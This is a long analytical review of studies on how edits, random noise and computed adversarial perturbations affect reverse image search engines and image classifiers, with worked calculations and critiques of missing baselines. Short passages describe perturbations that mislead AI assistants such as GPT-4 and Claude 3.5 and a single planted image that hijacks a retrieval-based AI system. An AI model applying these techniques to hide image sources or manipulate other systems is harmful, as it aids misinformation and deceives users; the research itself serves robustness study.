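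Google's suggested search words hint at what the wrong pictures showed. One unedited photograph of an object had a single match and no suggested words. In black and white, it brought up 14 pictures, 13 of them wrong, and the words "charles chaplin y edna purviance", two silent film stars. A photograph of a place went from five results, all correct, to 125, of which four were correct, and the suggested words concerned John F. Kennedy's Addison's disease. For a portrait, Google suggested "albert speer", Hitler's architect. The dissertation rates all of these suggestions as accurate, which is hard to accept when 13 of the 14 pictures found for the object photograph were wrong.

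These names suggest that the grey uploads were matching old black-and-white photographs. That would fit an engine that uses colour as one of several cues. Colour normally helps to exclude unrelated pictures, but it can't distinguish a grey upload from other grey pictures in the index. Any of them with a similar arrangement of light and dark might then pass the cut-off, while the true copy still passes because removing the colour hardly changes the light and dark areas.

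Shifting the hue does change them. A turn of 180 degrees replaces each colour value x of a pixel by

x′ = max + min − x,

where max and min are the highest and lowest of that pixel's three values. Take a yellow flower against a blue sky, and compute the grey values with the weighted sum given earlier.

| Colour | Before | Grey value | After the hue shift | Grey value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow flower | (230, 200, 40) | 191 | (40, 70, 230) | 79 |
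| Blue sky | (100, 150, 230) | 144 | (230, 180, 100) | 186 |
| Light skin | (200, 170, 150) | 177 | (150, 180, 200) | 173 |

The flower was lighter than the sky and is now much darker, so an engine that compares patterns of light and dark would register the edge between them as reversed. The skin looks blue to a person but keeps almost the same brightness. By this calculation, the hue shift should harm colourful pictures most and muted ones least.

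Most of Van Heerden's results fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. After the hue shift, Google failed to match 23 of the 92 object photographs it had matched unedited, 12 of the 97 places, and only 4 of the 99 people. The failures included pictures for which Google had earlier suggested "brightly coloured objects", "apricot", "bonbons du monde" and "sunset in australia". But Google also failed to match a classic truck and a folding camera, which need not be colourful, and it had not published the design of its engine.

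The search engines probably returned few wrong pictures because a landscape with an orange sky and purple grass has few lookalikes on the web. When a search misses the true copy, there is usually nothing similar to show in its place, so the user gets an empty list.

For the folding camera, Google listed no copies of the hue-shifted version but still suggested the words "kodak hand camera", so a tester who looked only at the words would have counted this as a success.

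### Collages and cut-out pieces

Van Heerden tested cropping only on collages, ten in all, each combining an object, a person and a place from the same set of photographs. Van Heerden searched each collage whole, then cut it into pieces in three ways: nine equal rectangles, four rectangles of the same size around the centre, and 28 pieces from a spiral grid, some of them tiny.

| Query | Searches | Searches with a true copy of a source photograph |
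|---|---|---|
| Whole collage | 10 | 8 |
| Nine equal rectangles | 90 | 47 |
| Four central rectangles | 40 | 22 |
| Spiral pieces | 280 | 86 |

Searches with the whole collages returned 431 pictures, all correct, but the results for each collage were usually copies of only one of its three sources. One collage showed an abandoned building in a valley, with an owl and a girl holding a radio pasted in. Searching with the whole picture returned 45 copies of the valley photograph and none of the other two. Searching with a rectangle around the owl returned 28 copies of the owl photograph, and a rectangle around the girl returned 151 copies of hers.

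Searches for two whole collages returned nothing, but searches for pieces of each led to a source. The dissertation recommends uploading a collage whole because searching by pieces takes so long. That is sensible for a first attempt, but a lecturer who gets no results or wants to know where the owl came from should try the pieces.

Very small pieces are of little use for finding a source. Google returned results for the largest pieces of the spiral in seven or eight collages out of ten, but returned nothing for several of the smallest. For others, none of the pictures it returned was a source, including all 235 returned for one small piece. These figures probably underestimate how well Google handled ordinary cropping, because many of the pieces were partly covered by another photograph.

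### Noise added to defeat the search, 2015

An image CAPTCHA, a test like reCAPTCHA, might ask which of several pictures shows a cat. A program can cheat by sending the pictures to a reverse image search and looking for "cat" in the file names and web addresses of the copies. In *Enhancing the Security of Image CAPTCHAs Through Noise Addition* (2015), Lorenzi, Uzun and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding enough noise to the pictures that the search would find no copies.

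The researchers collected 100 pictures from the web, ten in each of ten categories such as airplanes, cats and robots. They added impulse noise, three other kinds of noise and motion blur, and searched for every picture on Google and TinEye. If either engine returned even one match, they counted the noise as having failed for that picture.

At a noise level of 0.25, 92 of the 100 pictures had no match on either engine. Google still matched seven and TinEye matched three, including two that both engines matched. At 0.30, only one picture still had a match, a picture of a robot that both engines found.

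The noise was very heavy. If 0.25 is the density of the impulse noise, this noise alone affects at least one colour value in 58% of the pixels and keeps the PSNR at or below 12 decibels. The team's MATLAB software sets Gaussian noise by its variance, so 0.25 means a standard deviation of half the brightness range before clipping.

People also struggled with the noisy pictures. Lorenzi and colleagues tested the pictures on about 60 students, who could skip any they could not make out.

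| Task | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture in own words | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Choose one of four descriptions | 64% | 11% | 24% |
| Choose one of four descriptions or "not here" | 67% | 21% | 13% |
| Pick the picture that fits a word, from three | 78% | 12% | 10% |

Free description is the best guide to whether people recognised the subject, since the other tasks gave clues and allowed guessing, and fewer than half of those responses were right. The students saw no clean versions, so we can't tell how many of the errors were due to the noise. The paper also doesn't make clear which noise level they saw. The team considered the method workable for people, but the results are weak evidence for a gap between people and search engines, because the noise that hid the copies from the search engines seems to have hidden many of the subjects from the students too.

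The search results also lack a clean baseline. Lorenzi and colleagues say the 100 pictures were indexed but give the number of matches before editing for only one. Google had no results for 11 of van Heerden's 300 unedited pictures, even though all 300 came from Google Images. TinEye may have lacked more of the CAPTCHA pictures, because its index is separate and the team collected them through a general web search.

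Only one picture has a published baseline, a photograph of a cat for which TinEye found 16 copies. When the team added all four kinds of noise at the software's default strength, TinEye still found 9 to 11 copies, depending on the order in which the kinds were applied. The team also tuned the noise to the lowest level that left no matches, and reducing the first stage from 0.11 to 0.10 then brought back five. A copy search with a fixed cut-off could well behave this abruptly, because copies of one photograph have nearly the same fingerprint and so drop below the cut-off together.

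Impulse noise alone removed all matches for the cat picture at a density of 0.3, about twice the average density that defeated Google's labels in 2017. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on small fingerprints, but the result comes from a single picture on another company's engine, and Lorenzi and colleagues stressed that the limit had to be found separately for each picture. They also warned that an attacker might remove some of the noise with a smoothing filter before searching, and that pictures without much colour often couldn't be protected without becoming unrecognisable.

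### Photographs and diagrams on four engines, 2022

*Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (Jones and Oyen, 2022) compares Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex. In June 2022, Jones and Oyen uploaded 380 pictures to these engines from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia. About half were natural images, found by searching for "photo" and "photograph", and the rest were abstract images, found by searching for "diagram" and "schematic". The only change to the pictures themselves was resizing them to a width of 640 pixels. Jones and Oyen also replaced the file names and removed other information that might have revealed what a picture showed.

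The engines offered two lists, one of similar images and one of pages with the uploaded image. Jones and Oyen collected up to 100 results from each list. To decide whether a result was the same picture, they compared perceptual hashes of the upload and the result's thumbnail, because 154,191 thumbnails were too many to check by eye. About 5% of the thumbnails failed to download and counted as wrong, so the scores are a little too low.

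| Engine | "Photograph" pictures with page results, of 99 | "Diagram" pictures with page results, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 38 | 64 |
| Bing | 50 | 79 |
| Google | 76 | 97 |
| Yandex | 94 | 94 |

Google returned pages for more diagrams than photographs, but its results for photographs were much more often right. When Google returned pages, the first result was the uploaded picture for 82% of photographs and only about a third of diagrams. For Yandex, the figures were 83% and about half. Google's gap between photographs and diagrams widens to 54 percentage points if the first ten results are counted.

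The percentages leave out uploads for which the researchers obtained no page results. Google's 82% is 62 out of 76 photographs, or 63% of the 99 uploaded. Yandex's 83% is 78 out of 94, or 79% of the 99. Yandex is therefore clearly ahead of Google on photographs when all uploads are counted, although 82% and 83% are almost equal. The program that collected the results may have missed some of them, so neither engine's figures reflect its performance alone.

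Which list of results a tester checks matters even more than which engine they use. In Google's list of similar images, fewer than 15% of the results were the uploaded picture, whatever its category. Jones and Oyen suggest that Google was aiming for variety in this list. A tester who looked only at that list would wrongly blame an edit for the missing original, because Google rarely listed the original there even when the uploaded picture was unedited.

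Jones and Oyen found no evidence that Yandex did better because it had indexed more pages. They searched each engine for the word "Wikipedia", which returned 12.5 billion pages at Google and 5 million at Yandex. Such counts are a crude guide to how many Wikimedia pictures an engine has indexed.

Jones and Oyen left cropping, rotation and colour changes to a later study, for which these results would provide the clean baseline.

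### What an empty result page means

These results allow a rough estimate of how much a searcher can learn from an empty page. Let π be the chance, before searching, that the picture is online, and m the share of online pictures for which the engine returns nothing. If a picture that is not online always gives an empty page, then after an empty page the chance that the picture is online after all is

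πm / (πm + 1 − π).

The next table starts from an even chance, π = 0.5, and takes m from the three studies.

| Search | m | Chance that the picture is online after an empty page |
|---|---|---|
| Google 2013, unedited | 3.7% | 4% |
| Google 2013, black and white | 4% | 4% |
| Google 2013, shifted hue | 16% | 14% |
| Google 2022, photographs | 23% | 19% |
| Bing 2022, photographs | 49% | 33% |
| Google and TinEye 2015, heavy noise | 92% | 48% |

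With heavy noise, the empty page moves the estimate from 50% to 48%, so the searcher learns almost nothing. The same empty page would have been strong evidence for a clean or grey picture on Google in 2013. The 2013 rates are probably too favourable for pictures in general, because van Heerden took all the test pictures from Google's own results. The 2022 rates may be too unfavourable because of the collection problems, and neither set necessarily holds for today's engines.

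The searcher usually doesn't know what happened to a picture before it reached them. If its colours look natural and it has no visible noise, the upper rows are the better guide. If the colours look wrong, the searcher could turn the hue back by various amounts and search again, since the hue shift in van Heerden's test is reversible. Converting the picture to grey would not undo the shift, because the light and dark areas would still be wrong. If the picture might be a collage, the searcher can cut out the main objects and search for each. None of the three studies tested mirrored pictures.

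Trying a second engine also helps, but multiplying the two values of m would wrongly assume that the engines fail independently. All of them will miss a picture that has never appeared on a page open to search engines. Results can also disappear after legal complaints. Van Heerden found a few such removals, each marked by a notice at the end of Google's results.

A full page of results also needs checking. One unedited photograph from the "places" set brought up 40 pictures and the words "london eye", but none of the pictures was a true copy. Its black-and-white, high-contrast and hue-shifted versions brought up 28, 84 and 57 pictures, again with no true copies. Someone who had searched only with the black-and-white version would probably have blamed the missing colour, even though the search with the unedited photograph failed too.

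## Noise computed to mislead search engines

Lorenzi and colleagues needed noise so heavy to hide pictures from Google and TinEye that many students could no longer tell what the pictures showed. Noise optimised to mislead a search engine, which researchers usually call an adversarial perturbation, can hide a picture while being much fainter. Three teams tried such perturbations on live search engines between 2018 and 2021, and a few newer tests cover search engines and AI assistants.

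### What the calculation needs

Random noise has no aim. An optimised perturbation starts from an objective, a number that the calculation tries to make as large or as small as possible. Against an engine that compares embeddings, the objective might be to move the altered picture's embedding as far as possible from the original's:

make |f(x + δ) − f(x)| large, with no value in δ above ε in size.

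Here x is the picture, δ the perturbation, f the network and ε the limit on visible change. Without a limit, the calculation could turn the picture into a different one. If ε is 0.05 on a scale where full brightness is 1, no pixel value changes by more than 13 steps out of 255, and the PSNR is at least 26 decibels. Even at a density of 1%, impulse noise gives a PSNR of at most 26 decibels.

A numerical limit on changes to a picture does not guarantee that people will see the same thing in both versions. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that make decisions about pictures, therefore keeps only alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged, and audits a sample of the successful ones. The teams that tested live search engines relied mainly on such limits.

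A tester who has the network can calculate how each pixel value affects the objective. Outsiders usually have to compute the perturbation on their own network and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the search company's private one. Perturbations can transfer because networks trained on similar pictures often rely on similar features. Alternatively, an outsider can upload one version after another and use the results to improve the perturbation.

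### How close the nearest error is

A classifier's failure rate under random noise can be used to estimate how small a computed change could be and still mislead it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked this out for a flat decision boundary in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. In this model, each pixel value is a coordinate, so each picture is a point in n-dimensional space, and a flat surface separates the correctly labelled points from the mislabelled ones.

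Gaussian noise pushes the picture in all n dimensions, but only the part of the push that points straight at the boundary can carry it across. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. If the noise causes an error with probability μ, the distance from the clean picture to the boundary must be

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away.

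The noise itself is far longer. Its typical length is σ√n, and a colour picture of 224×224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, which gives

0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8.

The nearest error is thus about 167 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy version is.

At this σ, the random noise has a PSNR of 20 decibels. The smallest computed change would average 0.15 of a step, for a PSNR of 64 decibels. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it couldn't hold this exact pattern, and a practical change would have to be somewhat larger.

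Ford and colleagues found that several real networks behaved much as if their boundaries were flat, although they are not. For each test picture, they estimated how much noise produced a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, random noise with σ = 0.08 caused a picture of a panda to be labelled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024, so measuring the distance to one particular wrong label can make a picture seem much safer than it is.

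They also applied a theorem that holds for error regions of any shape. If Gaussian noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The distance can be this large only when the boundary of the error region is flat. The theorem also applies when the error is a search that misses the true copy rather than a wrong label. If an engine missed the copy for 1% of noisy versions at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy versions would lie within 0.23 of such a failure. The theorem doesn't give the direction of the failure, and finding it is the hard part without access to the network.

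### One pattern for every photograph

In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that can each be added to any photograph, instead of making a new one for each picture. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested content filters.) They used six retrieval models, which combined three families of network (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) with two ways of condensing the network's output into an embedding. They computed each perturbation from 1,691 photographs and tested it on standard collections of landmark photographs from Oxford and Paris.

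The pattern worked best on a ResNet, where it cut retrieval scores by 68% on average. In the easiest of the Paris tests, the number of correct pictures among the first ten results fell from 9.5 to 2.8. A pattern computed instead to change the photograph's category, as in attacks on labelling, cut the same model's scores by only 24%.

The pattern lost most of its power when the researchers moved it to another family of network.

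| Where the team tested the pattern | Average loss of retrieval score |
|---|---|
| The model it was made for | 48–68% |
| Same network family, embedding condensed differently | 35–68% |
| Another network family | 8–24% |

Someone attacking a commercial engine usually doesn't know the engine's model family and should expect results like those in the bottom row. The engine also shrinks uploads to an unknown size, which affects the result. Li and colleagues' pattern cut an AlexNet model's scores by 17% when they computed it for one fixed size of 362×362 pixels, compared with 57% when they varied the size during the calculation.

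The team then tried Google Images with 100 photographs from the Oxford and Paris collections. Of the pictures that Google returned for the clean photographs, 62.85% were missing from the results for the altered ones. This need not contradict the weak transfer in the laboratory, where scores drop only if wrong pictures displace right ones. The team had no list of right answers for Google, so any missing picture counted as a loss, even if an equally good photograph of the same cathedral replaced it.

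The paper describes no control for the Google test, such as a second search with the same clean photograph or a search with random noise of equal strength. The "Random" condition in one of its laboratory tests used a perturbation computed on an untrained network rather than random noise. This perturbation cut scores by 1.7% and 5.5% on two models, which suggests that the paper's pattern works by exploiting what networks learn in training. The result does not show how Google would have responded to ordinary noise.

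A repeated query would have been easy to add and could have changed the conclusion. Suppose that a repeat of the clean search loses a share r of the results, and that the perturbation independently removes a share c of the rest. Then

(1 − r)(1 − c) = 0.3715,

the share that survived. If r is 10%, the perturbation accounts for a loss of 59%, but if r is 50%, it accounts for only 26%. Google's lists certainly varied in van Heerden's tests of 2013. The pattern probably did disturb Google's results, but 62.85% is an upper estimate of how much.

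Google's suggested words also changed, in one case from "monochrome" to "tree". A photograph can be both.

### Fifty faces on four engines, 2021

Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) ran a better test in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, because they searched for copies and checked the results by hand. Their noise targeted a perceptual hash instead of an embedding.

They worked mainly with pHash, a public program that shrinks the picture to 32×32 grey pixels, breaks it down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 64 coarsest. Each becomes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether its strength is above or below the median. The distance between two pictures is the share of the 64 bits that differ. They aimed to raise this distance to a chosen target while keeping the visible difference small, as measured by a program designed to mimic human perception.

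A simulated search engine accepted matches up to a distance of 0.2. At a target distance of 0.15, it still returned the original in the first five results for 96% of ImageNet pictures. At 0.31, or about 20 different bits, it did so for none. Lorenzi's cat photograph had disappeared from TinEye's results just as suddenly.

Most hashes of this kind discard colour, so Hao and colleagues first computed the noise on a greyscale copy, which cut the number of steps by 87%.

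Noise designed for pHash was only partly effective against other hashes. The simulated engine still found 68% of the originals when it used Blockhash. The team therefore stretched each picture sideways by 10% and cropped it to its original width before computing the noise, which reduced the figure to 28%.

The team first tried the method on live engines with five faces from a collection of photographs that many websites had used. When they searched with the stretched version, Google's first ten results still included true copies for all five faces, while TinEye's left them out for two. The team then raised the target distance from 0.31 to 0.34 and the stretch from 10% to 24%, and searched for 50 faces.

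| Engine | True copy in first ten results, clean | True copy in first ten results, altered | Unrelated results, clean | Unrelated results, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

TinEye gave the clearest result, finding all 50 clean faces and none of the altered ones. The paper reports that the noise misled Google for 64% of the pictures, but this includes two faces that Google had also missed when they were clean. Google missed at least 30 (63%) of the 48 faces it had found when clean, and Yandex missed at least 14 of 43.

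The paper reports 100% success for Bing, but this figure is hard to compare with the others because Bing found only 17 of the 50 unaltered faces. The other 33 could not show whether the perturbation worked. In the small trial, Bing had found four of five unaltered faces, a much higher rate. All 17 matches disappeared when the faces were altered, so the changes clearly affected Bing, but it provided only about a third as many useful tests as TinEye.

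Newer services can also have low baselines. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark of video misinformation, used Google Lens to look for the sources of videos. The team searched with 16 frames per video and checked the first ten results for each frame, but found the source for only 26% of the videos. They explain that search engines do not reliably index video frames. If a study added noise to such frames and counted every failed search as a success for the noise, it would report a success rate of at least 74% even if the noise had no effect.

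Yandex returned nearly 15 times as many results for the altered faces, most of them unrelated, perhaps because it used looser matching when it could not find a close copy. TinEye and Bing returned almost nothing, so their 100% rates for unrelated results must either be based on very few pictures or include empty pages counted as wrong.

The computed noise may not account for all of this, because the team also stretched the pictures. Widening a picture by 24% and trimming it to its old width removes 19% of the scene and makes a face visibly broader. The team tested milder edits in the laboratory, where a 10% stretch, a slight rotation or a small crop moved the hash by only 0.095 on average, well within the cut-off of 0.2. But they describe no live searches with the stretch alone, at either strength. The table therefore shows the combined effect of the stretch and the noise. Comparing the small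 trial with the large one doesn't separate the two effects, because the team changed the noise, the stretch and the set of faces together.

A misleading image from November 2020 shows why hiding a source might matter. A cropped video frame spread on social media with the claim that a Pennsylvania election worker was filling in ballots. The worker was copying out damaged ballots, as the rules required, and the crop had removed the observers standing nearby. Google returned 160 matches for the cropped frame, including a newspaper article that explained this, and TinEye returned four. After the team altered the frame, Google returned 11 matches and TinEye none. A more strongly altered version, stretched by 30%, got no matches on either engine.

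### Searching several altered copies

Hao and colleagues suggest that users could defend themselves with a browser extension that makes several slightly different copies of a suspicious picture, searches for all of them and combines the results. Because the extension would alter the copies at random, nobody could compute a perturbation in advance that was sure to work on them. In a preliminary trial on Google with the altered faces, this method brought more true copies into the first ten results and reduced the share of unrelated pictures.

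How much the extra searches help depends on whether they fail together. If each copy had an independent 36% chance of finding the source, three copies would find it with a probability of

1 − 0.64³ = 74%.

Real searches are unlikely to be that independent. The copies all contain the same perturbation and the same stretch, and a random crop or a slight rotation may remove neither. A person investigating a photograph could do better by squeezing it to several widths, in case somebody had stretched it. This takes little effort, but someone still has to check any extra results by eye.

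The engine could instead compare several hashes for each picture. The researchers simulated an engine that used five hashes, but when they computed noise against all five at once, none of the originals appeared in its first five results. They point out that attackers have an advantage because they can spend a lot of computing time on one picture, while the engine must quickly compare each query with billions. The researchers propose an optional search mode with looser matching for people who suspect manipulation and will tolerate more wrong results.

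### Using Bing's replies to improve the noise

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, combined transfer with feedback from the search engine. They used the engine's rankings to train a stand-in network, computed a perturbation on it, and then adjusted the perturbation according to how many of the original results the engine still returned. Training the stand-in took 1,111 searches, and they used the same stand-in for all the test pictures.

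On Bing Visual Search, the method succeeded for 98% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an average of 33 queries each. Success meant that none of the original top results remained. This criterion is stricter than the one in the earlier Google test, which measured the share of missing results, but it does not require the new results to be wrong.

The success rate against Bing is surprisingly high. On three laboratory collections, the method succeeded for 69% to 92% of pictures. *QAIR* warns that it may fail when an index contains many relevant pictures, so Bing's huge index should have made it harder to mislead. Bing may have been more sensitive to the perturbation than the laboratory models were. Its results may also have changed from one search to the next, unlike those from a fixed laboratory collection.

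Repeated attempts would make any such variation more likely to produce an apparent success, because the method stops at the first one. If Bing returned an entirely new list by chance in 5% of searches, independently each time, 33 searches would have an 82% chance of producing at least one apparent success. It is not known whether Bing's lists varied that much, because the paper does not report a control of 33 searches with the unaltered picture.

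The stand-in did help in laboratory tests. On a collection of bird photographs, the method succeeded for 1% of pictures when it tried random directions and for 37% when the stand-in supplied the directions. Giving more weight to the highest-ranked results raised the success rate to 69%.

### A flower that retrieves a tower

A perturbation can also make a search engine respond to a picture as if it were a different, chosen picture. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) altered a photograph of a flower until its embedding matched that of a tower. People still saw a flower, but the retrieval system returned pictures of the tower. The team's aim was privacy, since this method would let someone check whether a private photograph was online without uploading the photograph itself.

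On four laboratory collections, pictures of flowers altered using AlexNet and tested on the same network retrieved the hidden targets nearly as well as the targets' own photographs did, with scores at most 1.2 points lower. But when the team altered the flowers using AlexNet and ResNet18 and tested them on VGG16, a network they had not used, scores fell by 35 to 73 points. On the Paris collection, the score fell from 54.0 to 6.6.

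This kind of transfer is harder than spoiling a search, because many changes to the embedding move it away from the right results, but only a few move it towards one particular tower. A change that works in one network's embedding may also be wrong in another's. In 2019, a user could not have relied on this method with a commercial engine whose network was unknown, and Tolias and colleagues did not test one.

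### Tests since 2024

By 2025, targeted perturbations had begun to transfer to live services. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public network trained to match pictures with text, to compute a single pattern that moved the embedding of almost any picture towards that of a chosen word or phrase. They did this without querying the services they wanted to mislead. The highest success rate they report across image search at Google, Baidu and the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD is 84%.

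If a tester chooses the target beforehand and an unrelated picture then brings up that target, ordinary variation between searches is an unlikely explanation. This makes the result better evidence of an effect than the earlier counts of missing results. Targets that the engine often returns anyway would still need a test with clean pictures. The researchers also invite readers to check an example by taking a screenshot, which suggests that the pattern can survive some resizing.

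The reason it transferred so much better than the flower is uncertain. CLIP was trained on a very wide range of pictures and text, so its features may resemble those of commercial systems more closely than AlexNet's did. The team also varied the scale, rotation and position of the pictures during the calculation to keep the pattern from depending too closely on one network.

The same method misled the AI assistants GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which can answer questions about pictures, with success rates of up to 80%. These rates may not hold for the newer models their makers have since released. *AnyAttack* (2024) had earlier tested altered pictures on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini by asking each assistant whether a text fitted the altered picture. It counted both "partially relevant" and "highly relevant" answers as successes, which is lenient because a vague text can be partly relevant to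 many pictures.

Labelling services have also remained vulnerable. *DP-TRAE* (2025) describes a method for protecting private photographs with perturbations that the owner can later remove. In a test on 50 pictures, the method changed the top three categories given by Baidu's object-recognition service for 92% of them. Many changed before the method reached its query limit, which the paper attributes to the perturbation already computed on a known model.

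No one appears to have published a repeat of the four-engine face test since 2021, so it is unknown whether TinEye, Bing and Yandex have become more resistant to noise aimed at their fingerprints.

All these tests altered the query. Tolias and colleagues had raised the possibility of altering pictures in the index instead, to make them appear in searches where they did not belong, but left it as an open problem. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) tested this on AI systems that answer questions by first retrieving images of document pages. The researchers added one computed picture to the collection. When they computed it using the system's own retriever, a version of CLIP, it ranked first for the targeted queries. Pictures computed using other models did so poorly that the researchers dropped them from later tests.

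## Laboratory tests of noise, colour and greyscale on known models

A researcher who downloads a model knows which one is being tested. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, so any change in its output comes from the edit. Someone who tests a live search or labelling service can't tell which model produced the answer, and the company may replace the model between two uploads. With a downloaded model, the researcher can also run thousands of pictures at several levels of noise and score the unedited versions for comparison. But a downloaded model may behave differently from the ones companies use.

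### ImageNet-C and its score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of damaged copies of ImageNet's validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training. It covers 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. Three are noise: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, and shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light in a camera. The rest are blurs, weather effects such as fog, and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 kinds, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles damage it was not trained on.

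The score compares a network with AlexNet, an older network from 2012. For each kind of damage, the tester adds up the network's error rates at the five strengths, E₁ to E₅, and divides by AlexNet's, A₁ to A₅:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better. The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

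With Gaussian noise added, AlexNet's error rate averaged 88.6% over the five noise strengths. ResNet-50, a newer network, had a corruption error of 80%, meaning its average error rate was 80% of AlexNet's, or 70.9%. Its error rate on clean pictures was 23.9%.

ResNet-50 scored better than AlexNet, but it was also much better on clean pictures, where AlexNet's error rate was 43.5%. A second score, the relative corruption error, therefore subtracts the clean error rates first:

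(70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1 = 1.04.

By this measure, Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-50's performance slightly more than AlexNet's. The next table gives the same calculation for other kinds of damage, using the published scores.

| Damage | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80% | 104% |
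| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 77% | 83% | 107% |
| Changed contrast | 85.3% | 61% | 71% | 89% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77% | 132% |
| Changed brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% | 62% |

Over all 15 kinds of damage, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative score of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks. Their results did include exceptions, such as ResNeXt-101, a much larger network with an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%. It made fewer errors than ResNet-50 and lost less accuracy when images were damaged.

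They also tried cleaning the pictures first, as the Washington team had recommended to Google in 2017. Their filter adjusted itself to the amount of noise it estimated in each picture, yet it raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the filter also removed fine detail from pictures without noise. This supports Li and colleagues' doubt about using one filter for everything.

ImageNet-C mostly tests visible damage. A companion set, ImageNet-P, uses much fainter changes and measures how often the top label changes, whether or not it was originally right. With minute Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's top label differed from that of the clean image about 14% of the time. Its top five labels also changed, by an average of 3.9 on a scale where swapping the first two labels counts as 2 and moving the third to the top counts as 4. Someone using such a network in 2019 would often have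 seen a different list after adding barely visible noise.

ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of damage include neither greyscale conversion nor a hue shift, so the effect of colour needs separate experiments.

### Shifted hues

Two members of the Washington team, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), tested colour changes in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, a year after testing Google's service. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and "value", which is the highest of its red, green and blue numbers. They then shifted the hue of the whole picture by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving the value unchanged. If the network's label did not change, they tried another random shift, up to 1,000 times per picture. The first attempt changed only the hue, and later attempts allowed increasingly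 large changes in saturation, so some pictures could end up grey or garish.

The accuracy of VGG16 fell from 93.6% to 5.7% when the attacker could keep trying new hue shifts, but the first random shift fooled it on only a little over 14% of pictures. The 14% is the better guide to what happens when someone applies a colour filter without thinking about the network. The 5.7% shows that nearly every picture has a shift that fools the network. By the definitions used so far, the first attempt is an ordinary edit, while the full search is closer to an optimised perturbation, even though anyone can see the change.

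Hosseini and Poovendran chose this method because they regarded the value as carrying an object's structure, separately from its colour. The separation is incomplete, because a hue shift can reverse which areas look lighter even when every pixel keeps its value, as with the yellow flower and blue sky earlier. A network that relied only on light and dark could therefore fail too. The experiment shows that recolouring misleads the network, but not that colour itself is the reason. Accuracy on plain greyscale copies would have helped to separate the effect of colour from that of lightness, but Hosseini and Poovendran do not report it.

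They also trained a VGG16 on both original and randomly recoloured pictures. The saturation shift in training ranged evenly from −1 to 1. A picture whose most vivid pixel has a saturation of 0.3 turns completely grey at any shift below −0.3, which would happen in 35% of its recoloured versions, so the network saw many grey pictures. This training raised accuracy under the full search from 5.7% to 69.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.7 points. Goodman and Wei also found a benefit from a defence that included random greyscale training.

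Hosseini and Poovendran do not report results by class, so we can't tell from their experiment whether images of frogs, which are often green, were affected more than images of trucks, which come in many colours.

### People and networks on the same pictures

The researchers who tested live services mostly relied on their own judgement that people would still recognise the edited pictures. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people recognise such pictures. People saw pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, chair and truck, and clicked on the category they thought was right. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing in the brain. Three networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) sorted pictures into the same categories.

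People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures, but people did much better on noisy ones. The noise test was harsher than adding noise alone, because both people and networks saw pictures that the researchers had first turned grey and cut to 30% contrast. The researchers then added a random number from a fixed range to each pixel (uniform noise). Only three people took part in the greyscale comparison, compared with five or six in the others, so it could have missed a small difference.

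Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle, which makes it hard to say which classes noise harms most. The network would have seemed almost immune to noise in a test that used only bottles, and almost useless in one that used cats, as Goodman and Wei's did.

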